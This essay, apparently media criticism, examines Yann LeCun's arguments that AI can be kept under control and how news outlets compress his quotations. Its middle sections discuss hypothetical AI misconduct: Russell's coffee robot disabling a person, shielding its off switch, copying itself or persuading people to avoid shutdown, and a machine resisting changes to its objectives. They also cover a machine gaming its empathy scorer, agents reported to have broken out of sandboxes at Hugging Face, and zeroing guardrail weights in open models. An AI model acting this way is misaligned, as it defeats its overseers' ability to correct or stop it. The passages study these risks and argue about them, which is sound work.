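Mathematics is the best test of whether language models only regurgitate. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists the main results of 2026. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds more results. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the proof.

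Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that Claude didn't find the proof alone, since Alpöge guided the work for months. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof should give people insight, which a 250,000-page one doesn't. Both are reasonable points about what the result means for mathematics. But the result still contradicts the claim that models only repeat their training data, because the data couldn't have contained a proof that nobody had found.

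The evidence about the physical world is more mixed. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That is hard to explain if language models have learned nothing about how objects move. But it still failed 39 times, and real environments are less orderly than a simulation.

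LeCun's comparison with driving has held up better. At Columbia he said that any 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, yet no car had level-5 automation, the ability to drive itself anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within set areas. LeCun said that existing self-driving cars "cheat".

He has also pushed back one forecast. In March 2023 he predicted that autoregressive models would fall out of use within five years. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he again said that within five years nobody in their right mind would be using them, at least as the central part of an AI system. The later forecast moved the deadline from 2028 to 2030 and allowed for systems in which a language model plays a smaller part.

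LeCun's forecast of "decades" is worse because almost nothing could refute it. He said human-level AI could easily take that long, not that it would, and a year earlier he had told Bengio it might take only a few years.

### "Except mathematics and software"

LeCun still thinks language models are the wrong approach to human-level AI. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reported from the RAISE conference in July that he considers them a dead end. But Park reported that in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun exempted mathematics and software from his complaint that AI repeats what people already know. He spoke after the Navier–Stokes result but before the Riemann proof.

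He gave a reason for the exception at the same event. According to IT Home's summary of a Korea Herald report, he thinks predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most real-world events are much harder to predict. This explains why a model might be good at routine code, but it doesn't explain the proofs as well, because no mathematician had been able to predict their steps.

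A better explanation may be that computers can check answers in both fields, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from what works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for decades, made a similar point in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. If he is right, LeCun's exception applies to many more subjects than these two.

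LeCun now exempts software from his criticism of language models, which makes his argument less reassuring about extinction. A system that can't load a dishwasher may still be able to break into computers, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face that July. AI companies would also need to automate software development if they wanted AI to build better AI. A reporter who quotes the cat comparison as a reason not to worry should therefore mention the exemption.

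Park also reported LeCun's claim that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and take over. But gradual progress can still surprise people. At METR's doubling time, the tasks AI can complete would become about ten times longer in a year, and Yudkowsky noted that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters didn't expect one until 2035.

After the proof, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said that superintelligence was arriving. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive would be a funny sort of superintelligence. He had used the same example at Columbia two years earlier, so he wasn't changing his standard. But people like Hinton were never worried about AI's ability to drive.

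Park's article and the IT Home summary of LeCun's remarks in Seoul both reported that he considers AI good at mathematics or software, but neither compared this with his earlier claims. In 2024 he had dismissed AI's apparent reasoning as regurgitation, without making any such exception. One more sentence would have shown readers how his position had changed. A reporter with time for a follow-up could ask him to name a practical task that no language model will be able to do, and a year by which he would admit he was wrong.

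## Explaining his argument that AI can be built to obey

LeCun considers today's AI dumber than a cat, but in his slides for a July 2023 lecture at MIT, he wrote that "there is no question" machines will eventually surpass people in every field (LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*). In the long run, his case against extinction therefore depends on his claim that people can build machines smarter than themselves and keep them obedient.

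News stories usually report this claim as a bare assurance, but the design behind it is simple enough to explain in a paragraph.

### Choosing the cheapest plan

A language model refuses a dangerous request because training has made refusals more likely, and LeCun thinks that isn't enough. According to JRJ, a Chinese financial news site, he conceded in Seoul in October 2026 that people can get around a model's restrictions with the right prompt and that fine-tuning alone can hardly control the model completely. Park, reporting on the same event, gave a more reassuring account, mentioning only that fine-tuning can stop dangerous answers.

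LeCun's alternative, objective-driven AI, would check each plan before acting on it:

1. The machine turns what its sensors detect into a summary of the current situation, adding anything useful from memory.
2. It proposes a sequence of actions.
3. Its world model predicts what situation each action will lead to.
4. It adds up the costs. A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail objectives penalise any harm predicted along the way.
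5. It adjusts the plan and repeats the process until it finds the cheapest one. Then it carries out the first action or two, looks again and makes a new plan.

Engineers call this model predictive control and have used it for decades to run chemical plants. LeCun wants a machine to learn the world model by watching, and wants the method to work for everything from moving an arm to planning a trip from New York to Paris.

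The rule for comparing plans is

total cost = task cost + *w* × guardrail cost

where the weight *w* sets how much the designers care about harm compared with getting the job done.

Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, a shortcut through a playground, or route B, the long way round. Route A has a task cost of 2 and a predicted harm of 1. Route B has a task cost of 5 and a predicted harm of 0.

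| | Total for A | Total for B | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 100, correct prediction | 102 | 5 | B |
| Weight 100, harm on A wrongly predicted as 0.01 | 3 | 5 | A |
| Weight 1,000, same wrong prediction | 12 | 5 | B |
| Weight 0, correct prediction | 2 | 5 | A |

If its prediction is correct and the weight is 100, the robot goes the long way. A customer who begs it to hurry can change the task but not the guardrail, so clever wording shouldn't work on it as it does on a chatbot.

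But the guardrail responds only to the harm the robot predicts. If the world model misses a child on the playground and predicts a harm of 0.01, the penalty will not stop the robot from taking the shortcut.

A higher weight helps with small errors like this one. It can't help if the model predicts no harm, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. A very high weight can also make the robot useless. If the weight is a million and the long route has a predicted harm of 0.0001, that route has a cost of 105, so the robot will stay at home if it can do so at a cost of 10.

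Searching through many plans makes prediction errors more dangerous. If the world model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly rating any dangerous route as safe, a robot that considers a thousand dangerous routes has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that looks safe, and it will favour that route if it also looks quick. V-JEPA 2, the robot arm system LeCun helped develop at Meta, considered about 8,000 possible movements each time it moved.

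LeCun acknowledges this problem in his MIT slides, which list "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve. As a partial remedy, he suggests having the world model predict several possible futures and planning for the worst of them. The robot would then go the long way if one of those futures included the child, but the remedy wouldn't help if none did.

The slides also describe a way to save time that could weaken the guardrails. Because searching is slow, the machine can train a second network to copy the actions that its planning produces, and then act directly on that network's output. A machine that did this would no longer be checking the guardrail costs before each action. It would be relying on trained habits, much as a language model does. (It could instead use the copied action as a first draft and then search as usual, which would be safer but slower.)

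V-JEPA 2 tests planning with a world model, but not guardrails. Its scoring included no penalty for harm. A reporter who hears that LeCun's design is safe could ask him which working system has guardrail objectives and who has tried to defeat them.

### The coffee argument

The design matters less if machines have no reason to resist people. LeCun thinks people expect a power struggle because they imagine machines to be like humans. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and no urge to dominate. Somebody would have to build that urge in, and LeCun sees no reason why anyone would.

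When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, Stuart Russell objected in the comments, and Bengio joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread, which is probably the best public record of what he thinks about these objections.

Russell argued that a machine can cause the same trouble without any urge to dominate. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee might be near a person who has a 1% chance of switching it off. The robot can press a button that disables the person. It gets the coffee 99% of the time if it leaves the person alone and every time if it presses the button, so it presses the button. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it is a step in the case for extinction risk.

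LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it applied only to a fantasy world, where people are clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but so "ridiculously stupid" that they give it no safeguards. He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. In Russell's example, a large penalty for hurting anyone would stop the robot from pressing the button.

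That is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection, but the harder version is that a penalty has to cover every way of avoiding the switch. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a machine nobody can switch off. A penalty for hurting people wouldn't prevent the force field, and if the designers banned force fields, the robot might copy itself to another computer or talk the person out of switching it off. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there are too many such exceptions to add one by one.

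LeCun thinks designers don't need to foresee everything, because they can add new terms when a machine misbehaves. He gave the example of Facebook, which stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his own point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

They were both right about Facebook, which made the mistake and then corrected it. But the software wasn't making plans to keep its old objective. A machine with a good world model might predict that engineers are about to change its objectives. If it judges that future by its present objectives, it will often rate the change as a bad result and preventing it as a good plan. LeCun didn't explain in the thread how an objective-driven machine would avoid this.

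Some philosophers doubt that machines would behave this way. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that a rational agent has no general reason to preserve its goals. A robot that drops the goal of fetching coffee isn't failing at any goal it still has. That may be right about rationality, but LeCun's machine would score future outcomes with its current costs, so it might protect those costs whether or not doing so was rational. The argument is also about changing a machine's goals, while Russell's example is about switching the machine off. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues more broadly that the leading mathematical arguments for power-seeking AI face five challenges. If he is right, Russell's toy example is a weaker guide to real machines than it looks, although that wouldn't show that real machines are safe.

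LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee. That reply doesn't cover a job with no end, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, the example another commenter had given him. He also said that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. But a program that has spread to many computers is harder to attack than a robot.

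Bengio, trying to keep the peace, suggested that the real difference was about how much risk to accept. He wrote that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1% would amount to about eight million deaths on average. LeCun would say the chance is much smaller. He told Russell that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that nobody had designed fossil fuel companies to threaten humanity.

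### Submission and empathy

In August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. LeCun wanted to hardwire AI so that it could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, subject to guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, but there would also be many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compared these guardrails to the instincts evolution gave animals.

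Hinton and LeCun agree that a safe machine would need something like built-in concern for people, but they disagree about how likely anyone is to build one.

The two guardrails can also conflict. If a robot's owner tells it to hurt a stranger, submission favours obeying while empathy favours refusing, and the result depends on which has the larger weight. If submission takes priority, the machine is only as safe as its owner. If empathy does, the machine may overrule people for their own good, perhaps even refusing to be switched off because it predicts that they will be worse off without it.

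Somebody also has to turn a word like "empathy" into a number that a machine can calculate. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun hasn't shown how to do this. In his 2022 paper, LeCun puts the machine's basic drives in a hardwired "intrinsic cost" module. He suggests that the module could include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as pleasure at seeing nearby people happy.

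Byrnes thinks some of these drives would make a machine harder to control. A machine with a drive to avoid a low battery would have a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicted that people might not recharge it. Designers could leave out that drive, but he suspects a capable machine needs curiosity to learn. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, would create similar problems.

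The paper describes the empathy part in only a few phrases, so he also tried to work out how it might operate. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate how happy or distressed everyone looks. Engineers could then train a network to predict those ratings and build it into the machine. But a machine built to seek high ratings might strap people to beds and keep them on a drug drip that left them delighted and constantly thanking it. Or it might find strange videos that make the network wrongly detect great happiness, and spend its time watching them.

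The playground problem can also occur in the cost module, which can give the wrong score to an outcome the world model predicted correctly. In both cases, a machine that searches for the plan with the lowest cost score will tend to find the mistakes that make bad plans score well. One reader told Byrnes that LeCun's cost module would work from the world model's summaries, not from raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the network harder to fool but didn't think it would solve the problem.

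In LeCun's defence, he described the 2022 paper as a position paper setting out his vision, and it describes every other part of the machine just as sketchily. Byrnes replies that safety can't be treated as just another detail. If biologists proposed creating a new intelligent species and had only a few sentences on why it would care about humans, he says, they should stop and work that out before doing anything else. He still thinks a solution probably exists, because human brains work in a somewhat similar way and people are sometimes kind.

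In his MIT slides, from about two months after Byrnes's post, LeCun lists how to learn the cost modules as another unsolved problem. He suggests that a machine could learn from examples of good behaviour, giving a low cost to whatever it observes. That might teach a robot to drive politely, but it is less likely to cover situations no person has ever been in, and a machine smarter than people could create many of those. Byrnes's objection therefore remains unanswered, and there may not be much time to answer it. At a conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years.

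His views on open models create another difficulty. According to the 2022 paper, the hardwired costs must be protected from change by learning or outside interference. In 2019, he had said that only an incompetent designer would leave out a way to add new terms. The two statements are compatible if the machine can't change its own costs but its developers can. But once a company publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them can change the costs too. Somebody who doesn't like the guardrail can set its weight to zero, as in the last row of the table, where the robot goes through the playground.

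### Jet engines

LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe gradually, as they did with aircraft. He doesn't claim that anyone can prove a system safe in advance. At Meta's press event in Paris in June 2023, he said that asking how to control human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before turbojets existed. He had made a similar comparison in a discussion with Russell in 2019, conceding that there would be mistakes and that "early jetliners lost wings".

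The history of aviation partly supports him. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first model of jet airliner in service, broke up in flight and killed 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and pumped water in and out of another Comet's cabin until the metal split. They concluded that repeated pressure changes had cracked the metal, and manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand those changes, following safety rules that nobody could have written in 1930.

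The method worked because most people survived the mistakes, the authorities could ground the remaining planes, and a Comet could not deceive investigators about its cracks. An AI smart enough to deceive them might be harder to learn from, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to build a safer version.

LeCun's best reply is that the dangerous version won't come first. In his slides, he says that machines will reach the level of cats and dogs before that of humans, so engineers can make their mistakes on weaker systems. This advantage should help them catch many faults. But testing a machine too weak to stop anyone from switching it off can't show whether a stronger one would try. LeCun's comparison makes safe AI sound achievable, but it doesn't show whether engineers will get enough harmless failures to learn from.

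### Somebody else might build it

He also said in Paris that if people realise a system isn't safe, they won't build it. A sensible person acting alone would hold off, but a company that does so may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Mallah said in the 2019 thread that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough.

Bengio worried that LeCun's argument depends on everybody being sensible. Even if researchers find ways to prevent accidents, he asked how they could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous AI out of stupidity or greed. He pointed to companies that had lied to sell cigarettes and oil. He added that as AI becomes more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

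In his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, Yoshua Bengio wrote that even if people learned to build safe superintelligent AI, it wasn't clear how they could prevent others from building the unsafe kind. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through Arguments Against Taking AI Safety Seriously*, he replies to those who trust companies to build only well-behaved systems. He argues that profit and the public good don't always coincide, and that existing laws may not correct this.

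LeCun argues that good AI will defeat bad AI. He told Russell that a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue one would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialists always beat generalists. He later called this the "Good Guys' AI police" on his MIT slides. JRJ reported that in Seoul he made the more modest argument that AI may eventually favour people who defend computer networks, because they usually have more resources and can share what they learn.

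That could well be true of computer networks, where defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a disease can spread much faster than people can develop and distribute a vaccine. The police also need to be trustworthy. Bengio inferred that Russell was worried about this in 2019, since a machine built to fight other machines could have badly chosen objectives too.

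Bengio has nonetheless come to accept a version of the idea. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is building an AI meant to be honest and act as a guardrail for other systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). But in AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he also calls for treaties and controls like those on nuclear arms.

LeCun hasn't given a comparable account of what would stop a careless company from going first. His design helps only if companies use it, and the agents they were selling in 2026 were mostly language models. This is probably the biggest gap in his case, because it would remain even if he solved every technical problem.

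### The agents of 2026

When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reporters had a real event to ask LeCun about. He told Forlini that the agents had done what they were asked and that the sandboxes were at fault.

He said much the same in Seoul about attacks on South Korean banks. The country's president had announced that AI seemed to have played a part in some of them, and the police were investigating (Lee and Goh, 2026, *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used in bank hacks*, Reuters). LeCun blamed faulty sandboxes and companies that use AI agents without enough security expertise. But if criminals had directed the AI at the banks, a better sandbox at the banks wouldn't have helped much.

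Safety researchers can accept most of LeCun's account of the Hugging Face hack. Forlini noted that an OpenAI safety researcher had also named poor understanding of cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm. Landymore (2026) reports in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control* that two of the godfathers of AI signed a letter in mid-October calling for an international body to set containment measures. They evidently also considered the existing sandboxes inadequate.

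The disagreement is about whether his explanation is reassuring, and it doesn't depend on whether the agents hated people or wanted power. Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what someone asked, but does it in a dangerous way. Hinton made this point about AI systems in September, in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." He warned that they may come up with intermediate goals that lead them to want to get rid of people.

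LeCun could fairly reply that these agents weren't objective-driven AI, and that a machine with proper guardrail objectives would have rejected the plan to break in. Nobody can test that until someone builds such a machine. The hack does count against his 2019 claim to Russell that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that arguing about the danger before anyone had a design for an autonomous system was like debating "the sex of angels". That was reasonable then, but it is no longer a good reason to put off the argument.

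The incidents are also awkward for his own safety plan. In 2019, he thought only a fool would build a powerful machine without safeguards, but by 2026 he was calling the safeguards at a leading AI company "horribly designed". His MIT slides had asked how to solve the alignment problem, meaning how to get AI to pursue what people actually want. His answer was trial and error, with testing in sandboxes.

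## Quoting him and writing the headline

LeCun's case that people can control AI takes several paragraphs to explain, and most news readers have seen only a few words of it. News stories keep repeating four of his phrases: "face palming", "preposterously ridiculous", "complete B.S." and "zero concerns". None of them means much alone. "Complete B.S.", for example, was his answer to a question, and outlets that repeated it often changed the question, which changed what his answer meant.

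### A post becomes an interview

On 4 May 2023, LeCun linked to somebody else's post on Twitter and called it "absolutely correct". He added that AI researchers mostly react to "these prophecies of doom" by face-palming. Nobody had interviewed him, and he gave no reason for thinking the prophecies wrong.

Twenty-six days later, the BBC used the post in its story about the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, writing that LeCun "has said these apocalyptic warnings are overblown". In that context, "these" seemed to refer to the new statement. "Overblown" was the BBC's word. Silicon UK closely followed the BBC's sentence, writing that LeCun "tweeted that these apocalyptic warnings are overblown tweeting that" researchers were face palming, but it also printed the original post with its date.

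CARE, a British Christian charity, also summarised the BBC's story. It wrote that some people "have responded" to the statement by calling such fears overblown, and that LeCun "told the BBC" about the face palming. The BBC had only quoted a tweet, which LeCun had written as a comment on another person's post before the statement existed. CARE presented the tweet as his answer to the statement.

CARE was probably right about LeCun's position. But its readers would think a BBC reporter had asked him about a warning signed by Hinton and Bengio, and that a sneer was the best reply he could manage. Adding "in a post on 4 May" would have prevented this.

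### What he called preposterous in Paris

On 13 June 2023, LeCun spoke at an event in Paris where Meta showed reporters its latest research. Kahn (2023), who was there for Fortune's AI newsletter, gives the fullest account in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*.

In Kahn's account, LeCun was talking about one scenario, in which people accidentally build a superintelligent AI and it escapes their control before they realise what has happened. He called this "just preposterous". Other outlets printed "just preposterously ridiculous", but this was probably the same remark, because both versions are followed by the comment that this is "not the way anything works in the world".

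He also gave reasons. He said people aren't stupid enough to hand "infinite power" to systems they haven't "thoroughly tested inside of sandboxes". He compared AI to the turbojet and thought language models had misled people about what advanced AI would be like. He agreed with those who say such models aren't safe ("They are right"), but he thought these models were "not the future".

Other versions of the remark had him dismissing quite different things:

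| Version | What he called preposterous | Reasons it included |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn's article | People accidentally building a superintelligence that escapes before they notice | Sandbox testing, turbojets, language models aren't the future |
| Headline of the same article | "A.I. doomers" | None |
| Mogg, opening | Talk of an existential threat | None |
| Mogg, further down | A superintelligent AI escaping human control | Off switch, people won't build unsafe systems |
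| Taylor | AI posing a grave threat to humanity | Off switch, people won't build unsafe systems, turbojets |
| Verdict | Warnings of imminent human-level AI | People won't build unsafe systems, turbojets |
| ABC News, as reposted by the AI Now Institute | Fear of an AI takeover | None |

ABC credited the phrase to MIT Technology Review, where LeCun had applied it to a superintelligent AI taking over the world. ABC dropped "superintelligent".

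The changes matter because LeCun's reasons fit only some of these versions. An off switch addresses the fear that a machine will escape. It doesn't help if a terrorist uses an obedient machine to design a germ, because the terrorist controls the switch. That would also be a grave threat to humanity, so Taylor's wording makes LeCun seem to dismiss a danger that his reasons were never meant to cover.

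Verdict's version makes LeCun look inconsistent. Verdict itself reported that he thought human-level AI was years or perhaps decades away. Four months later, according to Bengio, he agreed that it might take only a few years. A Verdict reader could reasonably have accused him of coming round to an idea he had recently called preposterous, although that remark was about losing control of AI.

Of these versions, only Kahn's article mentioned sandboxes, the part of LeCun's reasoning that readers would most have needed later. In 2023, LeCun was confident partly because people would test powerful systems in sandboxes first. By October 2026, he was blaming bad sandboxes for the hack by OpenAI's agents. He might say that those agents were nowhere near having infinite power, and that testing exists to find such faults. It is still worth asking him how the hack affects his 2023 argument, but a reporter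 whose notes contained only "preposterously ridiculous" wouldn't have known to ask.

### The missing "soon"

The Wall Street Journal published Christopher Mims's interview with LeCun on 11 October 2024. Mims asked whether to fear that AIs would "soon grow so powerful that they pose a hazard to us". LeCun replied, "You're going to have to pardon my French, but that's complete B.S." Mind Matters reprinted the exchange.

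Mims had asked about any hazard in the near future, not only one that would kill everybody. Most of the stories that followed were about humanity's survival and set no time limit. PC Gamer kept most of Mims's wording in its headline but dropped "soon". Slashdot said LeCun dismissed "worries about AI threatening humanity", and the games site 80 Level said he dismissed "concerns over AI", a phrase that could cover almost any objection to the technology.

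TechSpot wrote that the Journal had asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. The TechSpot article's opening also mentioned the prediction that AI will become smarter than people, then reported that LeCun thinks "such claims" are B.S. But he believes that prediction, and had said in Paris that there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people. Readers could work this out only further down, where the article explained that he isn't totally against the idea of human-level AI and simply doubts that language models will lead to it.

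"Soon" matters because of the reason he gave Mims, that today's models lack a cat's memory, its ability to plan and its grasp of the physical world. That is a reason to doubt that AI will be dangerous soon, but it says nothing about AI in thirty years. Without "soon", his reason no longer supports his answer. (He has a separate argument about smarter machines, that people can design them to obey, but a reader can't get that from the cat.)

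Slashdot also included an earlier remark by LeCun about timing. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI had written about the urgent need to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun objected to the urgency, replying that people first needed at least "a hint of a design" for something that could outthink a house cat.

Coverage included more of his reasons this time than it had after Paris. Slashdot, TechSpot and Mind Matters all explained what he thinks language models lack, and Clark opened his summary with LeCun's point that fluent language distracts people from the models' shortcomings. The cat comparison probably helped, because it is as easy to quote as the insult and contains some of the argument.

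TechSpot also reminded readers that LeCun had called warnings of a threat to humanity "ridiculous" the year before. His remark in Paris, sixteen months earlier, was about a superintelligence escaping by accident. TechSpot quoted one word of it, applied that word to any threat to humanity, and presented it as a view he was now repeating.

### Zero concerns about what?

Fortune reported in a headline on 1 October 2026 that LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the article, Forlini reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that he has "zero concerns" about the recent rogue AI incidents, including the Hugging Face hack. Whoever wrote the headline applied the quotation about the incidents to extinction.

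This barely misrepresents LeCun's view of extinction, since he isn't worried about it at all. But readers take quotation marks to mean that he used those words about that subject. The headline also left out the more surprising of his two opinions. LeCun had been predicting for years that AI wouldn't kill everyone, but the hack had already happened, to a real company, and he had no concerns about that either. Readers need to know he was talking about the hack to decide whether they find that reassuring.

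The next day, Constantin kept the two quotations apart in her first sentence. *Yann LeCun llama 'deluded' y 'crazy' a Dario Amodei* (Blanco, 2026) followed Fortune's headline and attached "zero concerns" to existential risk. Blanco also wrote that LeCun blamed the incidents on bad engineering, not on the poor cybersecurity that Anthropic complains about. But LeCun himself had made much the same complaint to Forlini.

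The French site Developpez.com did better by not quoting him. Its headline, which begins *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, says he has no fear of human extinction, a fair paraphrase of "at all". But it then says he thinks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is deluded "à ce propos" ("on that subject").

Taking "completely deluded" to refer to Amodei's views on extinction was a guess. In Forlini's article, the phrase comes straight after LeCun's claim that Amodei is "totally into" Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism, despite trying to keep a distance from it. Effective altruism is a philosophical movement, and many of its members worry about AI. Amodei denies being an adherent. LeCun may well think Amodei is deluded about extinction too, since he went on to call talk of AI killing everyone "incredibly destructive".

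Something similar had happened in May, when Axios reported that LeCun called extinction fears "extremely destructive". A day later, the headline on Angelo's article applied the same words to chief executives who hype job losses. Both accounts had some basis this time, because LeCun told Axios that a few high school students were depressed after reading that AI would take their jobs and "basically cause human extinction".

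### When he has longer to talk

In *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, Bojić (2025) compared two long interviews with each of the three Turing Award winners. Bojić began with a list of 48 topics in seven groups and marked every passage in the transcripts that touched on one of them. In the group about long-term dangers, such as superintelligence and extinction, Hinton had 28 passages. LeCun had five, and he didn't accept in any of them that extinction was a real risk. He had time to say more, since one of his interviews ran for more than two hours and forty minutes.

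Bengio mentioned extinction, or another species replacing humans, ten times. That figure isn't directly comparable, because Bojić rates Bengio "High" for long-term dangers overall, which requires more than 15 passages.

The counts should be treated cautiously. An interviewer who asks more about extinction will get more passages about it, and people ask Hinton about extinction because he is famous for warning of it. Bojić also did the coding alone, so there is no second reader's judgement to compare. Bojić found that LeCun's views stayed fairly stable, but the two LeCun interviews were only nine months apart, in March and December 2024, while Hinton's were from 2023 and 2025.

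In those interviews, LeCun argued that a machine would need "hard-wired drives" to want to dominate people, and that engineers can leave such drives out. Mogg, Taylor and Verdict had all quoted a short version of this from Paris, where he called AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". Readers who don't already know the argument will see only a comment on the psychology of worried people. Adding "because machines have only the drives engineers give them" would have restored the argument.

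Bojić also quotes LeCun predicting "a bright future for humanity if we do this right". The prediction is optimistic, but the "if" implies that people could do it wrong. None of the four famous phrases implies that possibility.

Bojić's sources included an interview LeCun gave to Lex Fridman in March 2024. Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* opens with LeCun's fear that proprietary AI will concentrate power, which he considers "a much bigger danger than everything else". Readers who know him only from headlines might be surprised that he thinks AI is dangerous at all.

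TIME interviewed him that January, shortly before giving him an award in Dubai. In its introduction, TIME wrote that he finds the claim that AI could pose an existential risk "preposterous", so even a long, careful interview used his word from Paris in its broader sense. But TIME printed the conversation as questions and answers, which let readers see what he was responding to. In one answer he listed abilities that AI systems lacked, and OODA Loop reprinted the list. Readers can later check which items on such a list have changed.

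LeCun is no politer in long interviews. In his 2023 interview with TIME, he compared fears of AI misuse to the plots of James Bond villains and said some people are "in the business of being paranoid". He added that there was "certainly no existential risk with current AI systems". The word "current" limits this claim much as "soon" limited Mims's question.

A reporter doesn't need two hours to do this well, though. Kahn explained the Paris remark, including the scenario and the point about sandboxes, in a paragraph of about a hundred words.

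### Are the headlines unfair to him?

LeCun has little reason to complain when reporters quote his insults, because he uses so many. In one conversation with Forlini, he called Amodei "deluded" and then "crazy", and described effective altruism as "super toxic" and a "complete disaster". He has given interviews for long enough to know which words will end up in the headline, and he obviously knows he is about to be rude when he asks a reporter to pardon his French.

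Most of the headlines also get his conclusion right. He doesn't believe AI will wipe out humanity, soon or later, and he would probably have given Mims the same answer if the question hadn't included "soon". Of the versions above, only Verdict's opening and TechSpot's attributed to him opinions he doesn't hold, so "distortion" is too strong a word for the rest.

But the short versions did make it harder for readers to tell when they should change their minds. "Not soon" applies only for a limited time. If his confidence depends on sandboxes, a leaky sandbox is a reason to be less confident. If it depends on what a cat can do and a language model can't, readers can watch for a model that does it. And if he was talking only about accidental escape, they know he hasn't ruled out a deliberate attack. Without those details, readers get a prizewinner's permanent assurance that there is nothing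 to worry about, which no event short of extinction could disprove.

Headlines about people who fear extinction lose details too. According to the headline on Taylor's story, almost half of chief executives "fear" that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. In the survey behind it, 42% of 119 people at a Yale summit, or about 50, said AI had the potential to do so in that time. The other 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried". The headline presented a view about AI's potential as a fear, left out the majority, and broadened LeCun's remark in its second half.

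Mogg quoted Hinton more carefully than he had quoted LeCun in his opening. He included both CBS's question about the chance of AI "wiping out humanity" and Hinton's answer, "That's not inconceivable." He also reported that Bengio was worried about more advanced systems, not today's. This took only a sentence or two for each man, and LeCun's answers would have benefited from the same treatment.

### Rewriting Fortune's headline

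Fortune's headline is the easiest to fix, because the article has the right quotation for each subject. It could have been:

> Yann LeCun not worried 'at all' about AI wiping out humanity, blames rogue agents on bad design

And the summary underneath:

LeCun told Fortune he has "zero concerns" about incidents such as July's hack of Hugging Face, because he thinks better-designed sandboxes would have contained OpenAI's agents. He has long argued that engineers can keep even smarter-than-human AI under control, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, fear engineers may fail.

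The summary separates his reason for dismissing the hack from his reason for dismissing extinction, so a reader can accept one without the other. The new headline is also about twenty characters shorter than the original, but it leaves out the insult to Amodei. An editor might reasonably worry that fewer people will click on a story about bad design than on one about a feud.

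## Reporting his departure from Meta and his new company

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave most of the interviews discussed so far. He left at the end of 2025 to start his own company, AMI Labs, which gave him a new financial interest for reporters to disclose. They could also now check whether his job at Meta explained why he doesn't worry about extinction.

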